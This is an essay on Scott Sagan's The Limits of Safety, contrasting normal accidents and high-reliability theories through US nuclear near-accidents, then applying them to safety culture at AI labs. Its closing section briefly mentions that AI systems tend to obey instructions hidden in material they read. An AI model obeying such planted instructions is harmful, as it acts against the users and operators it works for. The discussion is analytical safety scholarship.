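# Scott Sagan's The Limits of Safety and its use as a lesson for AI organizations

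## The two theories of accidents that Sagan tested

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons to test two theories about organizations that handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, well-designed and well-managed organizations can run such technology with almost no serious accidents. According to normal accidents theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run in some kinds of system. Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Writers on AI companies and military AI now draw on both theories.

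Sagan doubted that the American nuclear arsenal's record showed it was safe. No weapon had ever exploded by accident or started a war, and scholars, officials and the public took this apparently excellent record as a sign of safety. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese lecture slides on the book's first chapter, lists his reasons for doubt. Things that have never happened before happen all the time in history, and nuclear weapons had existed for only about fifty years, in the hands of a few countries. A fair estimate of the risk also has to count the near-catastrophes, most of which were secret. Sagan looked for them in formerly classified government archives.

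### Perrow's theory and Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He singled out two properties of technological systems. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee and cannot readily see. In a system with *tight coupling*, one event leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to intervene. *Normal Accidents* starts from the premise that anything can fail, including the safeguards. Now and then, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of such systems,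 though they may be very rare.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow traced the failures, most of which were trivial. A faulty check valve let water into a part of the plant where it did not belong, which probably started the accident. A relief valve stuck open, so the reactor lost coolant. The control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Emergency pumps began forcing in water. The operators then saw pressure rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the reactor, while it fell in the core. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. Fearing that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, they cut the pumps back to about half, depriving the core of badly needed cooling. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three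 minutes, so the operators had little time to work out what was happening.

A presidential commission mostly blamed the operators. Perrow thought this unfair, since the decision became an error only in hindsight and some of the manufacturer's own experts had shared the operators' fear. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the pumps running. Several months later, those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and they were revised again to nearly match the old ones.

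The episode also illustrates a dilemma about authority that is central to the theory. In a complex system, the people nearest the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise, because nobody can write a rule in advance for an interaction that nobody has foreseen. But tight coupling leaves no time to experiment, and one person's improvisation can set off trouble elsewhere, so everyone has to follow a plan that the center has drawn up and drilled. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled therefore needs local discretion and central control at the same time. The operators at Three Mile Island had to decide about the pumps before they could know what kind of leak they had, and therefore which instruction applied.

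### The four conditions of high reliability

High-reliability theory grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied organizations that seemed to do well in the conditions that worried Perrow: the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes a passage from the book in which Sagan says these optimistic researchers believed that good organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

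Sagan condensed this research into four conditions for safety and gave a counterargument to each, drawing on Perrow and on his own reading of organization theory.

| Condition | High-reliability theory | Perrow's and Sagan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | Leaders put safety first and make this plain to everyone | Safety is one of several goals that compete, and groups inside the organization want different things |
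| Redundancy | Backup parts and people make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Decentralized authority, with a strong culture and constant training | People close to a danger can act at once, and shared habits keep their actions consistent | Tight coupling also demands central control; military discipline conflicts with democratic values; nobody can train for events that are unimagined or politically unacceptable |
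| Learning from error | Trial and error works, with simulation and foresight to supplement it | Uncertain causes, denial of responsibility, faulty reports and rewritten history cripple learning |

The Berkeley group answers Perrow's dilemma with the third condition. If everyone has absorbed the same training and priorities, an organization can leave people free to act and still count on them to act alike. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini found that even the lowest-ranking seaman on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who critique both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, do not find the example very convincing, because low-ranking crew can decide only to abort, and they do so in fairly simple circumstances. When many decisions interact, people can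 cause an accident together even if each of them acts sensibly on their own.

Dulac and his co-authors' objection to the first condition seems even stronger. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when the main aim of flight operations was to launch and land aircraft safely and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. In war, carriers have other aims, including speed. Most organizations exist to produce something other than safety, and their employees notice what managers reward. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station, while its managers kept saying that safety came first.

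### How redundancy can cause accidents

The two theories disagree most sharply over redundancy, the use of backup parts, people or checks to catch a failure elsewhere. The case for it is simple arithmetic. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. Two circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand, but only if the failures are independent.

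A backup can do harm by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards might produce less security and described three further mechanisms.

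Common-mode failure is a single cause that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. An airliner flying out of Miami once lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Extra components can also bring new causes of this kind with them. Sagan's illustration is the number of engines on a jumbo jet: each added engine may keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. He supposed that 40 percent of engine failures would be of the destructive sort. If *p* is the chance that an engine fails, *c* the share of failures that destroy the other engines, and one working engine is enough to fly on, then the chance of losing an aircraft with *n* engines is

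1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last gives the chance that every engine fails but none does so destructively. With Sagan's 40 percent and, for illustration, the one-in-ten failure rate of Bendor's brakes, the chance of disaster is 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. The risk is lowest with two engines and rises with each one added after that. Real engines are far more reliable than this, but Boeing used the same kind of reasoning when it gave its 777 two engines.

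Social shirking occurs when guards or inspectors know about each other, and each may relax in the belief that someone else will catch the problem. It has no counterpart in machinery, since one brake circuit does not work differently because another exists. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, makes the plausible guess that shirking occurred with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, after reviews by more than a hundred people.

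Overcompensation means that people take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after two O-ring seals in a booster rocket joint failed in unusually cold weather. Engineers at Thiokol, the booster's maker, had warned about the cold the night before. Four senior managers there at first favored a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, the backup. They did not consider that the cold would stiffen both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had explained the same decision by the *normalization of deviance*, her term for people gradually accepting departures from safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. Sagan objected that she does not adequately explain why nobody demanded more time or more data. Overcompensation does explain this, but it is compatible with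 Vaughan's explanation, and one decision gives little evidence for choosing between them.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, accepted that these effects exist but pointed out that nobody had measured how strong they are. Sagan's model of shirking started with a guard who is 75 percent effective and took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each colleague added, so protection peaks at two guards and falls to zero at six. Bunn kept the rest of the model but multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added colleague. Protection then climbs to about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there. More guards may also fight better, because a force that expects to lose is likely to run, and a larger force can put two people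 on every critical task. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause backfiring. A simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. Sagan's argument refutes the assumption that another safeguard always helps, but it does not establish when to stop adding them, and he did not claim that it did.

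### Interests, blame and blocked learning

Perrow argued that the warnings before Three Mile Island went unheeded largely because they were lost among many others. In September 1977, the same valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had cut back the same pumps, but luckily the reactor was at only about nine percent of capacity. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with that equipment. The memo was passed between departments, and nineteen months after he wrote it the warning had still not gone out. Perrow did not find this scandalous, because the staff had other matters that looked more urgent and utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, far more than it could analyze.

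Sagan's main addition to the theory was to give more weight to motive. He borrowed from organization theory the view that large organizations are "organized anarchies", with inconsistent goals, technology that their own members understand poorly, and decision-makers who keep changing. Groups within them have their own interests, which an accident threatens because someone will have to take the blame. The people who know most about what went wrong therefore have reasons to deny responsibility or leave things out of the report. Senior officials may later retell the event as proof that the system worked. Secrecy, which a nuclear force needs for other reasons, makes such accounts harder to check. Better record-keeping could in principle reduce the noise that Perrow described, but it would not help an organization learn from a report that its author had good reason to falsify.

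Mascini (1998), in *Risky Information*, examined 208 accident and near-accident reports that employees of a large factory wrote between 1990 and 1995, and scored how harshly each one judged the person responsible. Employees were mildest about colleagues in their own unit and harshest about people in other departments. They were also harsher when an event had left no damage, so that an accusation was unlikely to have consequences. These two factors and the difference in rank together explained about 41 percent of the variation in harshness. Only 16 of the 194 cases in the main analysis concerned someone senior to the reporter. Mascini took the results as support for normal accidents theory. They support the theory's claim about learning, because the reports were skewed in a predictable way, in a factory that nobody had held up as a model of high reliability. The study does not address whether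 serious accidents are inevitable.

### Objections from both sides

The Berkeley researchers objected to how Sagan described their work. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* held a symposium on the book, and La Porte called his contribution "A Strawman Speaks Up". He argued that he and his colleagues had described how a few unusual organizations work. They had not promised that anyone who copied the four conditions would avoid accidents, and they did not regard their research as the opposite of Perrow's. The objection has some merit. Rochlin had already written in 1993 that these organizations are distinguished by how they manage risk and not by their absolute number of errors, which is a more modest claim than the one Sagan tested.

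Sagan's reply in the same issue, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", turned the discussion to interests and power inside organizations. Mascini remarks that, whether or not Sagan stated the theory correctly, it is still important to ask how far employees pursue goals that work against safety. If the Berkeley studies are only descriptive, as La Porte's defense holds, they give no assurance that a different organization with a different technology will be safe.

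Dulac and colleagues reject both schools in a critique that also appeared as a journal article (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). They argue that the organizations the Berkeley group studied were never complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors with few points of contact and keeping aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems on its roughly 4,000 most critical components. If anything, the success of air traffic control therefore supports Perrow's theory.

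They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to limit the harm. A ship, for example, can carry lifeboats even if no one has listed all the ways it might sink.

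On this view, both schools also confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what it is specified to do, whereas safety is a property of the whole system. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked. The landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software, as designed, treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. A backup copy of the software would not have helped. An operator can also be unreliable but safe, for example by breaking a bad rule and so preventing an accident.

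This is a good answer to Perrow's claim that nothing can be done, but it is less effective against Sagan. Dulac and colleagues grant that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more, and more efficiently, and that avoiding such systems means sacrificing other goals for safety. Whether an organization will make that trade depends on the conflicts of interest that Sagan described. Nuclear forces are an extreme case. In the book's conclusion, reproduced in the post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the military had to provide forces that would work even after a catastrophic attack, while never allowing a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized launch. Extra slack in such a system makes an accident less likely, but may also make the weapons slower to use.

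### What each theory predicts for nuclear weapons

Sagan chose nuclear weapons partly because they should have favored high-reliability theory. Preventing an accidental war was a high priority for American leaders. The people who handled the weapons lived apart from civilian society, under strict discipline and intense training, and there was no recorded accidental detonation. If the theory is right, the archives should contain evidence that safeguards caught errors early and that commanders corrected problems after each incident. Normal accidents theory predicts that dangerous incidents occurred where and when complexity and coupling were greatest, that the safeguards themselves caused some of them, and that the reports afterward concealed what had gone wrong.

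Sagan described a catch-22 in testing the theories. Because a near-accident did not become an accident, an optimist can always count it as proof that the safeguards worked, and more near-accidents give the optimist more proof. Counting near-accidents therefore cannot decide between the theories. Sagan instead looked for situations in which the theories made contradictory predictions, worked out where Perrow's theory predicted trouble, and searched the records of those operations. For each case he asked whether the four conditions were present and whether they had affected the outcome.

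## Near-accidents in US nuclear command and control

Sagan started with the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 22, 1962, after American spy planes had found Soviet missiles in Cuba, the US armed forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. Commanders had strong reasons to be careful, but they were also moving weapons to unfamiliar places and rushing unfinished radar stations into service.

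### The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962

The Air Defense Command scattered some of its nuclear-armed fighters among small airfields, where they would be harder to destroy. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, says these airfields could refuel and restart aircraft but do little else, because planners had expected the fighters to stay only a few hours. Most of the airfields had a single ordinary line to the command centers. One of the airfields was Volk Field in Wisconsin.

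Around midnight on October 25, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the area. Philips, a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, reports in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that the alarm at Volk Field had been wired wrongly and instead sounded the klaxon that ordered fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills at DEFCON 3 and believed that war had begun. An officer telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake, and a vehicle raced onto the runway with its lights flashing to stop the planes. Philips followed Sagan's book where his sources disagreed.

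McMullen and his co-authors place the confusion at Duluth and do not mention crossed wires. In their version, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the klaxon and sent out its alert aircraft to be safe, then recalled them before takeoff. The squadron had moved some aircraft to Volk Field two days earlier, so both versions may describe the same event. Afterward the Air Force changed the klaxon system at Duluth.

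It is unclear how close this came to war. Ray Klosowski, a retired general who arrived at the Duluth base about a year and a half later, argues in DNT Extra's *Did a black bear in Duluth nearly start a nuclear war?* (2021) that the pilots would have been in touch with their command center and that other measures would have kept them from firing. He is probably right that the pilots would not have started a war on their own. The more realistic danger was that they would fire a nuclear missile at one of the many American bombers then in the air.

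A few hours later, at 4 a.m. on October 26, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile. The base was a test site, but when the crisis began the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and long-range missiles, had put nuclear warheads on nine missiles there. One Atlas missile kept its test payload because it was due for a trial that week. According to a passage from Sagan's book quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), the base went ahead despite the crisis. Nobody in Washington had given a further order. None of the usual safeguards covered a test that was already scheduled, so nothing stopped the launch. The danger depended on what Soviet observers saw. Philips assumes that they were watching and would have known about the warheads but not about the test. That assumption is plausible, but relying on it makes this the weakest of the crisis cases.

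On the afternoon of October 26, 1962, a test missile fired from Florida worried the radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they could plot its course. Commanders then ordered that radar stations be told about test launches in advance. Two days later, just before 9 a.m. on October 28, Moorestown reported that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The office that normally warned them about satellites was busy with other work for the Cuban missile crisis, and the radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The alert went out to all of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command. After 9:02 passed without an explosion, the operators found their mistake.

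The new rule had covered test missiles but not satellites or test tapes. At 5:26 that afternoon, operators at a newly opened station in Laredo mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD believed the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct it. Again, the lack of an impact showed that the alarm was false. Waiting for an impact would be a poor safeguard if commanders had to respond before the missiles landed.

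### The bomber near Thule, January 1968

An early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. An attacker would have reason to destroy it first, so a sudden loss of contact might mean that war had started or that a line was down. On November 24, 1961, SAC lost contact with both NORAD and the radar sites at the same moment. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where, by Philips's account, a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. A B-52 circling near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

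In 1968 there were three ways to check whether Thule was still intact: direct radio contact, a backup relay through a B-52 overhead, and a *bomb alarm*. The alarm was a sensor that showed green at command posts in normal conditions, yellow if it lost contact, and red if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion.

On January 21, 1968, the B-52 on this duty caught fire. *Command and Control*, a short article on the audio company PS Audio's website, traces the fire to rubber cushions that blocked a heating vent. The crew bailed out before they could contact SAC headquarters. The pilotless aircraft flew over the base and hit the ice seven miles away with four nuclear bombs on board. The bombs' high explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

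Designers could not then guarantee that an accidental detonation of those high explosives would never set off a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion at or near the base would have turned the alarm red and cut off radio contact with both the base and the bomber. Anyone at headquarters who checked all three channels would have seen each one indicate a Soviet attack. Officials in Washington would have had little reason to suspect an American bomber, because the flight map the president had approved showed no route near Thule.

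Sagan treats the crash as a case of redundancy creating a hazard because the B-52, a third channel for ruling out a false alarm, carried nuclear bombs that could have made all three channels fail together. The extra engine in his jumbo jet example poses a similar risk.

The argument depends on a nuclear explosion that did not occur. A crash on the base without one might have silenced the radio and the bomber, but the alarm should then have shown yellow, though even that was not certain. During the power failure in the northeastern United States in November 1965, circuit errors made two bomb alarms show red in different cities, and the government's Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert. The case shows that a calculation treating the channels as independent would have been wrong. It does not establish that the flights did more harm than good overall, and the bomber had served its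 purpose in 1961.

The US ended its airborne bomber patrols the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants missiles taken off high alert. The crash was also one reason for a 1971 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding accidental war. The US did learn from its accidents, but slowly. Seven years before the crash, a B-52 had broken up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them had failed.

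### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at four command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD checked with its radar stations and satellites, which had detected nothing, and the alert was over in six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president was to command US forces in a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

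A famous story about the November 9 false alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became secretary of defense, wrote that a 3 a.m. telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call canceled the alarm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, dates the story to November 9, but Philips puts the start of that day's alarm at 8:50 in the morning. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an earlier false alarm, on October 3, when Odom, the aide who called Brzezinski in Gates's story, was himself woken at 4 a.m.

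Officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive's editors call this a distortion. NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings, and a simulated attack appeared on the live display. Engineers could never reproduce how it got there. NORAD's staff had foreseen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. The facility did not begin operating until September 1980.

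In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that he was unsure whether a person or a computer had caused the alarm, but that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another. Less than three months later, at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display went blank, then showed land-based missiles. Displays at the Pentagon's command center then showed a different attack.

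In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the false data to a message that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began changing some of the zeros to twos, which turned the test message into a false warning. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its own officers could not see that they were reporting an attack.

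Officers at all the command posts recognized the error within minutes because the sensors showed no attack, the numbers made no sense, and different posts' displays showed different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensor data themselves because the satellites and one type of radar sent it directly to them as well as through NORAD. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

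On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. The false data again went out to SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines. NORAD switched to a backup computer only after that. Its engineers later added checks on outgoing messages, a display of what the other posts were receiving, and a different format for the line check. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. When Secretary of Defense Harold Brown reported to Carter in July that the suspect circuit would not fail again in tests, Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

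The precautions after November did not prevent the June alarms because they addressed a different fault. GAO judged both kinds of failure preventable and attributed them to procedural mistakes and insufficient software checks. Sagan blamed the design of the command system and criticized officials for pointing to cheap chips and wrong tapes instead. The line-check message and the refused request for a test computer support his argument about design. His wider criticism of the organization has less support. GAO did find badly fragmented management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices working on the computers, but linked it to delays, not the alarms. Hart and Goldwater were also disturbed by the divided command of the warning system but found no evidence that it had contributed to the alarms.

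After a false alarm in November 1979, the State Department told NATO allies that fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. Sagan found that there had been no such alert. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the false alarm, Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote privately that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

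### Working safeguards or good luck

None of these events led to an accidental war or a nuclear explosion. Hart and Goldwater wrote that during the June 1980 alarms "the total system worked properly", because people recognized the machines' error and prevented any irrevocable action. This conclusion is consistent with high-reliability theory. Sagan replied that the same alarms might have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

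These readings can be compared by what stopped each event. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were caught mostly by independent sensors that designers had provided for this purpose. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes the early-warning satellites' most important work so far as reassuring leaders that nobody had launched missiles. These cases favor high-reliability theory and count against any claim that redundancy usually backfires. The other cases are less reassuring. At Moorestown, the backup radars were off, and the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. At Volk Field, an officer made a telephone call, which could have been local initiative or luck. At Thule, the bomber missed the base and its bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, though nobody could have guaranteed this beforehand.

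Repeated mistakes would also count against high-reliability theory, which expects organizations to learn. Robertson notes in a review of *The Limits of Safety* that Sagan used another DEFCON 3 alert, during the Middle East war of October 1973, to check for learning. On October 25, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan set off the alarm for the whole base, and B-52 crews started their engines. Test data caused false warnings in 1962 and 1979. However, the sites and equipment were different, and neither the Thule crash nor the faulty line check is known to have been repeated.

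Sagan's reading would be weaker if planned safeguards had caught the errors every time and serious incidents had become rarer after each repair. The warning failures after 1980 partly fit this description. According to Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer whom the Archive cites, they continued but did not set off alerts. The November 1979 alarm also fits Perrow's theory badly in one respect. NORAD had foreseen the hazard and knew how to remove it, but a decision about money prevented the repair. That is closer to Sagan's emphasis on competing goals than to Perrow's unforeseeable interactions.

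The absence of war is weak evidence for either side. Philips supposes that each of his twenty mishaps had a one in 100 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of surviving all of them would then be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. If the risk was only one in 10,000 each time, the chance would be 99.8 percent. Survival was therefore likely at either level of risk, even though one is a hundred times the other. Survival is evidence against much larger risks, since at one in 20 the chance falls to 36 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would have varied between mishaps.

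### Selection and missing cases

Philips chose his mishaps because they were alarming, and Sagan looked where Perrow's theory predicted trouble. This is a fair way to learn whether safeguards can fail, but it cannot show how often they do, because it leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. Hindsight makes the problem worse, since an analyst can always imagine one more failure that would have turned a false alarm into a war.

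Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 through June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and equipment changes, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. No event had ever led to a missile attack conference, which would include the president. A believer in high reliability can reasonably take these figures as evidence that the screening worked. But two of the four serious alarms, those of November 9 and June 3, came from the warning system's own computers and not from any real object in the sky.

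In the defense publication Warrior Maven, a commentator who favors keeping land-based missiles similarly wrote that in nearly forty years of nuclear seminars he had heard of no threat conference at which a president had to consider using a nuclear weapon. This is a good reason to distrust stories in which the world was minutes from destruction, but it isn't conclusive, because in 1962 some nuclear weapons could be fired without a president's decision. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia that October, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that each pilot could have fired at his own discretion.

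The list of known cases is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of computer and communications faults that sent out false information, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. Philips suspected people hid other mishaps to avoid blame. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, notes that the full record of weapons accidents is still secret. Schlosser obtained a document that listed at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. Sagan thought his own cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg" because the archives were so hard to search. Even less is known about the Soviet side and the other nuclear states.

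More hidden cases would not automatically strengthen Sagan's argument. If there were ten times as many false alarms as we know of and still no war, then each false alarm was less dangerous than it appears, but the system failed more often than its managers admitted. Minor faults that nobody recorded would change the total risk much less than serious errors that someone had a motive to conceal, and Sagan's theory predicts that the serious errors will be missing.

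### Whether the risk has fallen

Some of these dangers have probably shrunk. American bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons on airborne alert in 1968 and came off high alert in 1991, so a crash like the one near Thule is now far less likely. NORAD no longer tests software on its live warning computers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which stresses the danger, grants that safeguards have made an accidental launch or explosion improbable. In most of the incidents on its list, only one or two things went wrong, and a disaster would have required several.

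In 1985, in its testimony *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO told Congress that NORAD had worked on its problems but "the false events have not stopped". On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite that was working properly had reported five American missiles because of sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty called it a false alarm, partly on instinct, although procedure required him to report an attack. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the news had not reached them.

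Some accidents since then have involved weapons handling and launch control rather than warning systems. In 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and for 36 hours nobody in the Air Force noticed they were missing. In 2010 a launch center in Wyoming lost contact with fifty nuclear missiles for almost an hour because someone had installed a circuit card incorrectly.

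Blair also argued that American planning had weakened an older safeguard, which was waiting to see whether warheads landed. In the late 1970s the military adopted the option of launching missiles during an attack, before the first warheads landed. The operators at Moorestown discovered their error in 1962 when the predicted impact time, 9:02, passed without an explosion. A president who intends to launch on warning cannot wait for that evidence. If China adopts the same policy, a third country's warning system could produce a false alarm with only minutes to correct it. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, and missiles cannot be called back, unlike the bombers whose crews started their engines in 1980.

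## Safety culture at frontier AI labs

The first writers to apply this research to AI drew on its optimistic side, high-reliability theory. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that when an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organization. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies", raised the idea for companies that build AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), cited Perrow's view that accidents are normal in complex systems, but they too recommended that labs adopt high-reliability practices.

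Sagan has had a smaller part in the discussion. No lab document or public statement by lab staff seems to cite him, though one may exist. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites him, mainly on how political pressure and bureaucratic interests shape the behavior of units inside a larger institution. Its central idea comes from Diane Vaughan, who thought the managers behind the *Challenger* launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Sagan put more weight on people protecting their own interests. The difference matters for AI labs because better information might correct an honest mistake but would do little if people had a motive to ignore it.

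The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. One known weakness of AI systems is that they tend to obey instructions hidden in the material they read. Willison, a software developer who recommended Rehberger's essay, worried that nobody would care about this weakness until it caused visible economic harm.

### Four ways to drift toward an accident

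Barkett and colleagues argue that a lab can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward disaster, because the drift happens through those same processes. They find four mechanisms in three historical disasters and see all four in AI development.

| Mechanism | Historical case | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: safety work looks like friction, until those urging caution have to prove danger | *Challenger*, after repeated launch delays | Competition among labs, and between the United States and China |
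| False assurance from prior success | *Challenger*, where each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy: division of labor and hierarchy keep information from people who could act on it | Three Mile Island, where operators handled anomalies informally and did not report them | Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives |
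| Erosion of independent oversight | The Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Labs write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they grant that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Their evidence about the labs is weaker. They assert that the burden of proof has shifted at AI labs as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before the labs were competing to sell chatbots. Their evidence for structural secrecy is better. It comes partly from safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first, though people who leave in protest are not typical of a company's staff.

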